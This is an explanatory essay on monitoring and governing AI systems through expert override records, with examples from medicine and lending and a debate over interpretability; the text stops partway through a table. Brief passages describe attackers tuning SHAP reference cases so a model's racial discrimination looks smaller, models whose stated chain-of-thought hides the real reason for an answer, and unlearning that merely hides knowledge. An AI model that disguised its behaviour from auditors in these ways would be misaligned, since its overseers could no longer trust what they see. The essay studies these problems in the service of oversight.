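# Expert oversight patterns as a way to explain and govern AI behaviour

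## What does it mean to explain and govern AI through expert review?

Explaining and governing AI through expert review means collecting professionals' judgements of AI outputs in a standard form, studying them in bulk to find where a system goes wrong, and changing how people use the system as a result. Professionals who work with AI make these judgements routinely. A radiologist accepts one reading and corrects another, a loan officer approves an applicant the software would have turned down, and a lawyer strikes out a drafted clause. Reviewers can study these judgements without looking inside the model. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) develops the idea most fully. It proposes finding AI risks in the records of many expert–AI interactions, much as epidemiologists find health risks in populations.

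In an invented case, a man sees his family doctor about three months of back pain. The clinic's AI system recommends referral to a spinal surgeon. The doctor disagrees, enters "physiotherapy, review in six weeks" and moves on to her next patient. The clinic's software stores the recommendation and the reasoning that came with it, and records that she didn't follow it and what she chose instead.

The doctor gets little from this record beyond a note she can point to if the man comes back worse. The clinic gets more, since its managers can see who decided what, on what advice, and can check later how the patient is doing. The record is harder for the AI's developer to interpret, because clinicians depart from recommendations for different reasons. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists five. The clinician may know something that isn't in the chart. She may have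 the same facts but judge them differently. She may agree but have no time today, or a clinic protocol may forbid the recommended step. Or she may lack the skill to carry it out. In the paper's example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a certain heart-failure drug on his own refers the patient to a cardiologist to be safe. Only some of these reasons count against the AI's advice, and an entry that says only "not followed" doesn't show which one applied.

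A thousand records don't remove that ambiguity, but they can show patterns that a single record cannot. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration*, Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) followed 15,196 telephone consultations in which an emergency physician gave a second opinion on advice that triage software had given to phone-line nurses. The software follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense. The physicians agreed with it in 56% of cases, chose something less urgent in 34% and chose something more urgent in 10%. Most disagreements were therefore toward less urgent care, which fits software designed to be cautious.

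Of the patients whom physicians moved to less urgent care, 32% still went to an emergency department within 72 hours, which sent 92% of them home. This is mildly reassuring about the physicians' judgement, but it doesn't show that the downgrades were safe, because the researchers did not look at deaths or missed diagnoses.

### Why study outputs

The obvious alternative is to examine the model's internals to find out why it recommended a surgeon. Researchers have traced individual circuits in some large models, but Tempest-Walters doubts that such methods are sufficient for deployed systems today. One popular technique, SHAP, scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, but it has to approximate these scores for long texts because there are too many word combinations to test. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. And when researchers switch off a component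 to learn its function, other components may compensate.

Even a faithful technical explanation might not help the family doctor much. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed the research on professionals who use AI and found that they often reject such explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task. The explanations can also lead them to rely on the AI too much.

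Institutions are already deciding whether to trust these systems. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The adviser's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed by it. Regulation will not settle the question of trust soon. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 delayed the European Union's obligations for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and those for most AI-enabled medical devices to August 2028.

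Experts who read a model's outputs can quickly find problems that headline scores do not show. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), an expert clinician checked a language model's medication reviews of real British patient records. The model flagged every patient who had a problem with their medicines (100% sensitivity), but it got every issue and every proposed remedy right in only 46.9% of patients. The clinician did not need access to the model's internals to find this, and the evaluation describes each kind of failure along with the patient's circumstances.

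Tempest-Walters adds that records of outputs have a practical advantage, because they survive a change of vendor or an upgrade, while an analysis of one model's internals has to start again with the next model. The records do survive, but it is less clear whether their lessons still apply, since relying on old override rates for a new model assumes that it fails where its predecessor did.

### The basic terms

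Here, an expert is someone with professional knowledge of the task, who may know nothing about machine learning. An output is whatever the AI system delivers for use, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a paragraph of a contract. In expert review, an expert judges an output against a stated standard, such as a clinical guideline. An override is a record of the expert's decision not to follow the output, and the corrective option is what she chose instead. In the back-pain case, the corrective option was physiotherapy.

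Classification means sorting outputs, or experts' objections to them, into kinds. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists commented on an AI's recommendations for 60 visits by 20 patients, and the researchers grouped the comments into six recurring failures. Two of these were treating discontinued drugs as if the patient still took them and recommending drugs that were hard to get locally. A single remark about an unavailable drug is easy to dismiss as a quibble, but several suggest that the system lacks information about the local pharmacy, which an engineer can address.

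The hardest term to pin down is the reference answer, the verdict used to score an output as right or wrong. Sometimes it comes from a later event, such as a borrower defaulting, but often it is just another expert opinion. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) tested a Brazilian system that decides whether to authorise a referral at once or ask for more information. For the reference answer, two physicians assessed 1,750 referrals separately and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, they agreed on 79.8% of the referrals. Their chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches expected by luck given how often each physician chose each answer, was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

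The AI agreed with the two physicians' consensus 71.6% of the time, and the regular human gatekeepers agreed with it 52.2% of the time. A different pair of physicians might have reached a somewhat different consensus, so these figures alone don't show that the AI makes better decisions than the gatekeepers.

A reference answer loses more of its value if the expert has already seen the AI's output. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians picked a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, this figure measures how often they agreed with the AI and can't be used to determine the AI's accuracy.

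### Two meanings of "oversight pattern"

Engineers and AI governance researchers often use "pattern" to mean a design. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) lists "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" as oversight patterns. In the first, a person intervenes in each decision, and in the second, a person watches the system and steps in when needed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word in the same way for approval before an AI agent acts, inspection afterwards, and rules that halt the agent when it meets a risky situation. Tempest-Walters instead uses "pattern" to mean regularities in what experts do, such as oncologists consistently rejecting one kind of treatment suggestion.

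To avoid confusion, this section uses "oversight arrangement" to mean a design that sets who reviews which outputs, when, and with what power to change them. An "override pattern" is a regularity in the record of those reviews.

The arrangement and the pattern need separate names partly because the arrangement shapes the pattern. On the triage phone line, physicians changed the software's advice in 44% of the recorded consultations. But nurses chose which calls to pass on, and the health system encouraged them to do so when the software recommended immediate care. Such calls made up 73% of the sample. The line handles more than 400,000 calls a year, and physicians gave no opinion on the great majority. Because the 44% covers only calls that nurses chose to pass on, it isn't the software's general error rate. If the health system had sent physicians a random sample of calls, the figure could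 have been very different, even with the same software and physicians.

### Explaining, governing and training

Explaining an output can mean giving a reason to doubt it or saying why it occurred. Governing it means changing what people do about it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), a study of pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, shows how much explaining and governing can differ. It examined about 1,500 different alerts, again rule-based rather than AI, that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

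Staff dismissed an alert about unverified home medications 99% of the time, and one about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. Those rates were enough to cast doubt on both alerts, but to learn why they kept misfiring, the team had to ask a panel of more than thirty specialists, and the two causes turned out to be quite different. The medication alert went off when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The suicide alert was triggered by a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else. The panel also reviewed an alert that prompts nurses to plan early for discharge. Staff dismissed it 86% of the time, but the panel concluded that the hospital needs it to satisfy regulators.

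Governing starts when the hospital acts on the review. It could change when the medication alert appears and what triggers the suicide alert, but it has to keep the discharge alert, however often nurses dismiss it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes similar interventions for AI systems at several levels. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report. A system designer who sees performance drift over many cases retrains or redesigns the system. A compliance officer uses patient reports to force a change that the hospital's obligations require.

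Training on human feedback uses similar raw material for another purpose. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, engineers fit a "reward model" that predicts which one people prefer, and they then adjust the AI to produce outputs that score well. Singh and colleagues propose to treat clinicians' overrides as comparisons of this kind. Suppose the AI recommends action $r$ and the clinician does $a'$ instead. Their model gives the probability of that preference as

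$$P(a' \succ r \mid s, c, \kappa) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R^*(s,a',c) - R^*(s,r,c)]\big)$$

where $s$ is the patient's condition, $c$ the payment contract the clinician works under, $R^*$ the true value of an action, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The unusual ingredient is $\kappa$, the clinician's skill in the relevant area. The factor $\beta$ rises with skill. When it is close to zero the probability sits near one half whatever the two actions are worth, so the override of an unskilled clinician teaches the reward model almost nothing.

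They added this term because of a specific danger. If 35 of 50 primary-care doctors decline to start a heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it, naive training would conclude that the drug is bad advice, and the AI would gradually stop recommending it. A hospital manager who read the same 35 records, with reasons attached, might offer the doctors a course and leave the AI alone. That is the contrast in miniature: training turns the judgements into an altered model, whereas explanation and governance keep them readable and can work without altering the model at all. (Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of their method. It also has to infer skill from behaviour, because clinicians don't label their own overrides "I didn't know how".)

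The two uses can overlap. Tempest-Walters complains that retraining happens weeks or months after the errors and that professionals aren't told which outputs have changed, yet he also wants to give engineers collections of expert corrections to train on. Deciding to retrain is a form of governance, but retraining doesn't explain anything to the doctor who has to use the new version.

### What the idea needs

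Explaining and governing AI through expert review requires experts who judge reliably, records that capture their judgement, and someone who acts on those records.

Even specialists can be unreliable reviewers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience Levels*, clinicians looking at images of the ear rejected an AI's diagnosis 104 times after first reaching a different one themselves. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those cases, so it would be a mistake to count all 104 as AI failures. Errors that experts share with the AI are a bigger problem for oversight, because they produce no override and the record shows agreement. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only when clinician and model do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

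Records of expert review can fail to show how the experts made their judgements, and collecting more of the same records would not help. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals* covers more than four million overridden alerts. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which barely explains the decision. They entered their own text in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were gibberish such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

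Two papers propose better formats for recording expert review. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle Biopsies* recommends storing the model version, the AI's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed that diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestion. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, specify a format that keeps the exact edit a person made to an AI's draft and the reason for it, whereas many current systems save only the final text. Neither format can ensure that a tired clinician records her actual reasoning.

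Finally, someone with authority has to read the results. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes formal sign-off from review that questions the evidence, and notes that such review depends on an institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, finds hospitals' capacity to monitor and govern deployed systems "uneven and underdeveloped".

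American bank regulators call what is missing "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, says that people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A loan officer who overrides the same bad recommendation every week may well have the expertise and independence but lack the standing. The guidance does not cover generative AI, so a bank that uses a chatbot to advise on loans has to decide for itself who gets that standing.

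## In what sense does an override pattern explain an AI's behaviour?

An override pattern can explain why someone should doubt an AI's output, but on its own it doesn't explain why the model produced it. Tempest-Walters argues that a reason for doubt is often all an institution needs, drawing on public health, where officials have acted on statistics long before anyone understood the disease.

### The argument from public health

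The argument has two premises. The first is that associations have historically justified action before anyone knew the mechanism behind them. The second is that AI failures have a stable association with observable features, such as a conflict with a clinical guideline. If both are true, institutions can act on these associations without understanding the model.

Tempest-Walters supports the historical premise with well-known cases. In the 1850s John Snow traced cholera in London to contaminated water, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer, first by comparing 709 patients with people who didn't have the disease, and then by following 34,439 male British doctors from 1951. In these and other studies, smokers' risk was nine to thirty times that of non-smokers. American officials acted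 on the evidence in the 1950s and 1960s, but researchers didn't identify how a chemical from tobacco smoke binds to DNA until 1976.

He also cites Joseph Goldberger, who began studying pellagra in 1914. The disease killed at least 100,000 Americans between 1907 and 1940, and the medical establishment insisted that it was infectious. Goldberger noticed that it varied with diet. Better food eliminated it in Mississippi orphanages. He recommended brewer's yeast for 50,000 flood survivors, and it cured thousands of people.

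The historical premise is true, but these researchers had more than a correlation. Snow compared London houses supplied by different water companies and found that the cholera death rate was eight to nine times as high in those whose water came from a dirtier stretch of the Thames. Goldberger changed people's diets and saw pellagra disappear. Doll and Hill showed that smoking came before the cancer and that heavier smokers got it more often. The history therefore supports acting without a mechanism when there is good evidence of a cause, but not whenever there is a strong association.

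The outcomes also differed in kind, since opinions about tobacco could not change who had died. Tempest-Walters counts an AI output as a failure if an expert overrides it, or if the expert accepts it and the result is bad. An override is a judgement, and he acknowledges that experts may share a prejudice, so he wants data on later outcomes to correct their judgements.

The premise about AI is empirical, and the paper supports it mainly with illustrations. In one, an AI recommends rejecting a mortgage applicant whose credit score is low because of a medical bankruptcy but who has paid every bill since. Mortgage advisers override 68% of such rejections. Of the 340 borrowers they approve, 2.8% default, compared with 3.6% across the lender's portfolio.

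Even if these figures were real, the gap between the default rates could easily be luck, since 2.8% of 340 people is about ten defaults and 3.6% would be about twelve. The figures also cover only applicants the advisers chose to approve, and nobody knows how those they turned down would have done. Still, ten defaults in 340 loans makes a true rate far above 5% unlikely for the kind of applicant the advisers approve. A lender could reasonably decide to review rejections of such applicants.

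### Reasons for doubt and causes

Tempest-Walters compares his kind of explanation to a risk calculator. A doctor can learn that a 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and cholesterol has a 20% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years, and can start treatment without examining the patient's arteries. Similarly, an oncologist might learn that a recommendation resembles earlier ones that contradicted treatment guidelines, 75% of which experts overrode. She then has a reason to check the recommendation, although, as Tempest-Walters says, she has learned nothing about the model's internal computations.

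Many override patterns give good reason to expect a certain behaviour from an AI without showing what causes it, just as a falling barometer gives a sailor good reason to expect a storm but doesn't cause the storm. These patterns are still useful for prediction, but someone who wants to repair a model also needs to know what causes the behaviour.

The paper's chess demonstration shows the difference, though Tempest-Walters draws a different lesson from it. He gave GPT-2, a small, old language model, a position in which White has a king, a queen and a rook, and asked for White's best move. GPT-2 answered that it was to move the pawn. SHAP ranked "king" as the word that contributed most. Tempest-Walters, acting as the expert, then recorded that White has no pawns and that the right move is for the rook to take Black's pawn, which forces mate in six.

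His record is more useful to a chess player, but "White has no pawns" is a reason to reject the move and doesn't explain why GPT-2 suggested it. The model may be unable to reconstruct a board from a list of squares, or pawn moves may just be common in writing about chess. SHAP doesn't settle this either. It was also never meant to detect illegal moves, so beating it at that task is little evidence of which method explains the model better.

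The analogy to smoking has a further problem. Smoking and lung cancer are separate things, which is why the link between them was a discovery. The main predictors in AI epidemiology are two ratings of the AI's output. The alignment score measures how well the output fits the institution's guidelines and practices, and the accuracy score measures how correct its factual claims and reasoning are. (A language model assigns both scores, so the output is rated by the same kind of system that produced it.) If a doctor overrides a recommendation because it breaks a guideline, the alignment score might predict her override very well, but largely because it measures the same fault she objected to.

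Features of the case are more informative than ratings of the output. For example, if overrides cluster among applicants with a medical bankruptcy, an engineer can guess that the model treats a credit score as fixed and ignores signs of recovery. She can test this guess without examining the model's internals, by changing only an applicant's payment history since the bankruptcy and running the model again. If the recommendation never changes, however good the history, she has learned something causal about the model's behaviour. The explanation comes from this experiment, which the override pattern helped her choose.

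### Three hard cases

**Different faults can produce the same override pattern.** The Mayo Clinic's alerts about home medications and its alerts about suicidal thoughts had nearly the same override rate but unrelated faults. Specialists could find those faults because the alerts followed written rules. Suppose two clinics use language models that keep recommending drugs the local pharmacy doesn't stock. The doctors' overrides would look the same in both clinics, even if the faults were different. One model might never receive the stock list, so an engineer would need to connect it. The other might receive the list but fail to use it when patient histories are long, so it would need different instructions or retraining.

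Something similar happens with "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, but someone who read only the models' wrong answers could easily conclude that it was gone.

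**A high override rate may reflect difficult cases.** Suppose experts override a model's recommendations in 40% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones, wherever it is used. The override rate would be 33% in a specialist clinic where 80% of cases are hard, and 12% in a general practice where 20% are hard. A manager who compared the two rates might conclude that the clinic had a worse model, even though both sites use the same one.

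Epidemiologists deal with this by comparing people within the same group, such as an age group. Tempest-Walters proposes dividing cases by risk level, meaning how much harm a bad decision could do. That helps an institution decide where to spend its reviewers' time, but it doesn't remove the confusion, because a high-risk case can be simple. The institution would need to measure difficulty separately, for example by recording how often two experts disagree when neither has seen the other's verdict. Even without such a measure, the pattern is a fair reason to be careful with the model's advice on hard cases, but it isn't evidence that the model is defective.

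An update can break the association. Cigarettes changed slowly, but a vendor can replace an AI model in months. Tempest-Walters proposes showing staff figures pooled across models until there is enough data on the new one. These could be far off. In his own illustration, 75% of a certain kind of output is misaligned across all models, but only 58% when it comes from GPT-4. Staff may keep getting warnings about a fault that the vendor has fixed. Worse, they get no warning about a new kind of fault, because nobody has overridden it yet.

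I think updates are the most damaging of these cases for the public health argument. Unknown causes and difficult patients limit what an institution can conclude about the model, but the institution still has a reason to doubt it. An update can remove that reason as well.

### What evidence beyond correlation would help

In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before inferring a cause from an association: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist. Several are of little use here, but the mortgage example shows how others would help.

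Strength requires a comparison. An override rate of 68% means little until the lender knows the rate for its other rejections:

$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{P(\text{override} \mid \text{medical bankruptcy})}{P(\text{override} \mid \text{other rejection})}$$

If advisers override 60% of the other rejections, the relative rate is about 1.1, and the bankruptcy hardly matters. If they override 7%, the relative rate is about 9.7, within the range of the figures for smoking. The result would be consistent if the ratio were similar with other advisers and in other branches. There would be a gradient if advisers overrode more often the longer an applicant had gone without missing a payment.

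The AI's output always comes before the override, but the timing of the alignment and accuracy scores matters because the proposed system adjusts them based on earlier overrides. A fair test would fix the scores first and then check whether they predict what experts do with new cases.

Experiments would add the most, and they are much easier to run with AI than with people. Doll and Hill could not compare the same doctor with and without smoking, but an engineer can submit the same application a hundred times with one detail changed. A lender could also show a warning to a randomly chosen half of its advisers and compare the loans the two groups make. Rerunning the application would show what drives the model's recommendation, and the trial with advisers would show whether the warning helps, so an institution could learn either one without learning the other.

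Hill also thought that the evidence required should depend on the action. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking. By that standard, a modest override pattern justifies a second look at some loan rejections. Retraining the model, or blocking a whole class of its recommendations, should require stronger evidence.

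### The case against looking inside

Tempest-Walters answers the complaint about missing mechanisms by arguing that a pattern can also guide the search for a mechanism. Goldberger's work on diet led researchers to look for a missing nutrient, and in 1937 Conrad Elvehjem identified it as niacin. Likewise, if loan officers keep correcting a model that confuses temporary hardship with chronic debt, researchers could look for the mechanism first in the parts of the model that process time.

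This reply fits awkwardly with the rest of his paper, which argues that current methods for studying a model's internals are inadequate for large systems. If he were entirely right about that, researchers would have little use for his directions, but some of his objections are stronger than others.

Against feature attribution, he argues that the sums are too large. SHAP is an approximation of the Shapley value, which for word $i$ in a text of $n$ words is

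$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of words, and $f(S)$ is the model's output given only the words in $S$. The formula averages the difference that word $i$ makes when added to every possible selection of the other words. A text of 20 words has about a million selections, and one of 300 words has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The results for long texts therefore have to be approximated, though that alone doesn't make them wrong.

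His point about manipulation is more worrying. In an experiment he cites, attackers chose SHAP's reference cases so that race appeared 90% less important to a model, while the model went on discriminating as before. This matters a great deal if the company under audit supplies the cases. But override records have a similar weakness, because whoever picks the outputs for review can raise or lower the override rate.

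His doubts about chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, are well founded. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models drifted towards "(A)" on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the reason. Tempest-Walters's own records include a field for the model's justification, but he uses it differently, as a set of claims for the expert to check. That is reasonable, with one catch. If the justification played no part in producing the answer, an expert who refutes it has not found the fault in the model. (Experts' own stated reasons can also echo the AI's arguments.)

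Recent work has weakened his case against mechanistic interpretability more than his other arguments. Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace the computations inside a model. One of his main objections is that single neurons, the small units that make up a network, mix unrelated concepts. He cites a 2020 paper about an image model in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

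Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that 2020 paper who now works at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and his colleagues had misread their evidence. He wrote that faulty architecture and weak tools had made the neurons look more tangled than they were. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job.

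Other researchers have reached compatible results with different methods. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model by its neurons was as compact as using sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate a model's concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" to the output in both cases, which explains why it responds to topics that seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or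 less.

That last finding is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still do different things on different occasions. The dispute isn't over. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), also from Anthropic, still treated neurons as contributing to several features depending on the context.

Scale also remains a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many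 per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single answer gets longer as models grow.

So Tempest-Walters can no longer assume that neurons are too muddled to study, but his proposal doesn't need that assumption. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its neurons, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on the labs' unpublished architectures. Lack of access is a better and longer-lasting argument for studying outputs than the model's supposed illegibility.

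The two kinds of research could also help each other. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which expert reviews could provide. But neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, some of which might not yet have appeared in any record of overrides.

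Both kinds of research can also find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical tests showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The same advice applies to analysing overrides. An analyst who tests 1,000 kinds of output for unusual override rates at the customary 5% threshold should expect about fifty false alarms even if none of the rates is truly unusual.

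### Experts who interpret explainability outputs

Experts can also review what an explainability tool reveals about a model, instead of the model's outputs. UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI in health care* describes a study led by Courtney Lyles in which a panel from several disciplines does this. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account with Lyles as a senior author, gives the details.

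The team used StylEx on models that predict medical conditions from images. StylEx generates altered versions of an image to show which visible changes raise or lower the model's prediction. The nine panellists were a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, two social scientists, and the AI researchers who had built the system. The clinicians first described each change in plain language and suggested a medical reason for it. The social scientists and the device researcher then looked for other explanations, including flaws in data collection. Finally, the whole panel agreed on a summary.

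One model associated eyeliner with low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The clinicians pointed out that menstruation can cause anaemia, so the model might be using make-up as a proxy for menstruation. The panel then asked whether the link would hold in a dataset containing only women, or only people with darker skin. A clinician working alone might not have asked all of these good questions.

They are still only questions, and answering them would require running the model on those groups. A panel's consensus can't replace that. The panellists also weren't independent of one another. According to *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), which reports the StylEx work, the social scientists could see the clinicians' notes. Sharing notes makes sense for a group trying to generate ideas, but it makes their agreement weak evidence that an idea is right.

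The eyeliner case also shows that override patterns can miss a model's reliance on a poor clue when its predictions are correct. If a model correctly predicts anaemia because the patient is wearing eyeliner, a doctor who checks the prediction against a blood test has no reason to override it, so her record would show a model that works. The overrides would begin only when the hospital used the model on patients for whom the clue fails, such as anaemic men.

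## Who reviews what, and when?

Oversight arrangements differ mainly in which of an AI system's outputs a person reviews, and whether the review happens before or after those outputs take effect. For example, a doctor might read each recommendation before acting on it, while a hospital committee studies error rates every quarter. Both are overseeing the system, but they catch different mistakes and leave different records. There are six basic arrangements, and organisations often combine them.

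### Approval, monitoring and escalation

In the most familiar arrangement, someone with authority reads each of the AI's recommendations and must accept, change or reject it before anything happens. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that works this way. Its AI makes a recommendation on each credit application, but credit officers decide, and the number of officers who must review it depends partly on the size of the loan. Tempest-Walters's proposal relies on the same arrangement.

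Review time grows with every output. If an AI drafts 1,000 letters a day and each takes three minutes to check, the checking takes 50 hours a day. Reviewers under this pressure may start approving by habit. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information contradicts it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff who accept outputs quickly.

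A less labour-intensive option is to let the AI act while someone watches who can stop or correct it. For example, the wearer of an insulin pump that sets its own doses monitors readings and alarms, and takes over if something looks wrong. One person can often watch several systems at once. But warnings have to arrive early enough for that person to act, and, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive watching. When this kind of oversight fails, the person typically intervenes too late or not at all.

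Escalation saves reviewers' attention by sending them only the uncertain cases. At an insurer in Jorgensen and colleagues' collection, the AI can deny a claim on its own if the claim is simple and the AI's confidence score for denial is above a threshold the insurer has set. A claims analyst decides everything else. Escalation fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because no analyst sees those cases. Since the AI can deny claims on its own but not approve them, its unreviewed errors all harm customers, whose remaining safeguard is the right to appeal.

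Sometimes the AI affects only how soon a person reviews a case. In another deployment, radiologists read CT scans in order of the AI's risk score, starting with the patients who seem to be in most danger. If the AI misses an abnormality, a radiologist may read that scan later than if the scans were read in order of arrival.

### Second reviewers, samples and trends

An organisation that doesn't trust a single reviewer can have two people judge the same output without seeing each other's verdicts. They then discuss any disagreements or hand them to a third person. The Brazilian study of specialist referrals used two physicians this way to produce its reference answers. Using two reviewers at least doubles the reviewing time, and settling disagreements can take a lot more. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, had this problem when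 choosing papers for a literature review. When they assessed 455 papers in full, the chance-corrected agreement between reviewers was only 0.28, and they had to discuss their disagreements.

Two reviewers can also be less careful than one if each leaves the hard work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they mapped a hiring process with two designated overseers whose roles were unclear.

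Which outputs get a second review also matters. Jorgensen and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical social media platform. If a moderator decides that a post breaks the rules, a second moderator must check it before the platform removes it. If the first moderator decides that the post is fine, it stays up without a second check. The second moderator can therefore catch wrongful removals but not harmful posts that the first one let through. Her review also isn't blind, because she knows that her colleague wanted to remove every post she receives.

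Random sampling fixes the reviewer's workload in advance. A reviewer checks, say, 200 of last month's 10,000 letters, chosen at random. Every letter is equally likely to be checked, including those the AI produced with high confidence, but this is a poor way to catch rare, serious errors. If ten of the 10,000 letters contain a dangerous error, there is about an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them. If the letters have already been sent, the check also comes too late for the people who received them.

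The last arrangement, periodic review of aggregate behaviour, doesn't require anyone to read individual outputs. Staff look at totals and trends, such as error rates by month or by ward, and investigate when something changes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has built a system for this, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System, or VAMOS. ("Algorithmovigilance" means continued monitoring of algorithms after they go into use.)

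*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team developed VAMOS. They held nine design sessions with clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts to make early prototypes, then built a working version and interviewed eight people about it. Specialists from several disciplines also checked the interface for usability problems. VAMOS has performance dashboards covering the hospital's AI tools, summaries that users can expand for more detail, and a separate page for each model.

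Much of the difficulty was organisational, because the people who need to notice that a model is deteriorating and the people who can respond work in different parts of the health system. VAMOS at least shows both groups the same figures. The study was about design and did not measure whether the hospital now catches failing models sooner.

Nirujan and colleagues found the same gap more widely when they reviewed 44 studies of tools for running AI responsibly. The tools included software for detecting drift (a gradual change in a model's data or performance) and keeping audit logs. Few studies tested the tools in realistic conditions, and the tools rarely connected a warning to a person accountable for it.

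Averages can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which a committee might reasonably attribute to chance.

| Arrangement | What a person sees | Example | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Every output, before it takes effect | Credit officers deciding on loans | Time for every output | Approval by habit |
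| Monitoring with power to intervene | Readings and alarms while the AI acts | The wearer of an automated insulin pump | Constant attention | A late or missed intervention |
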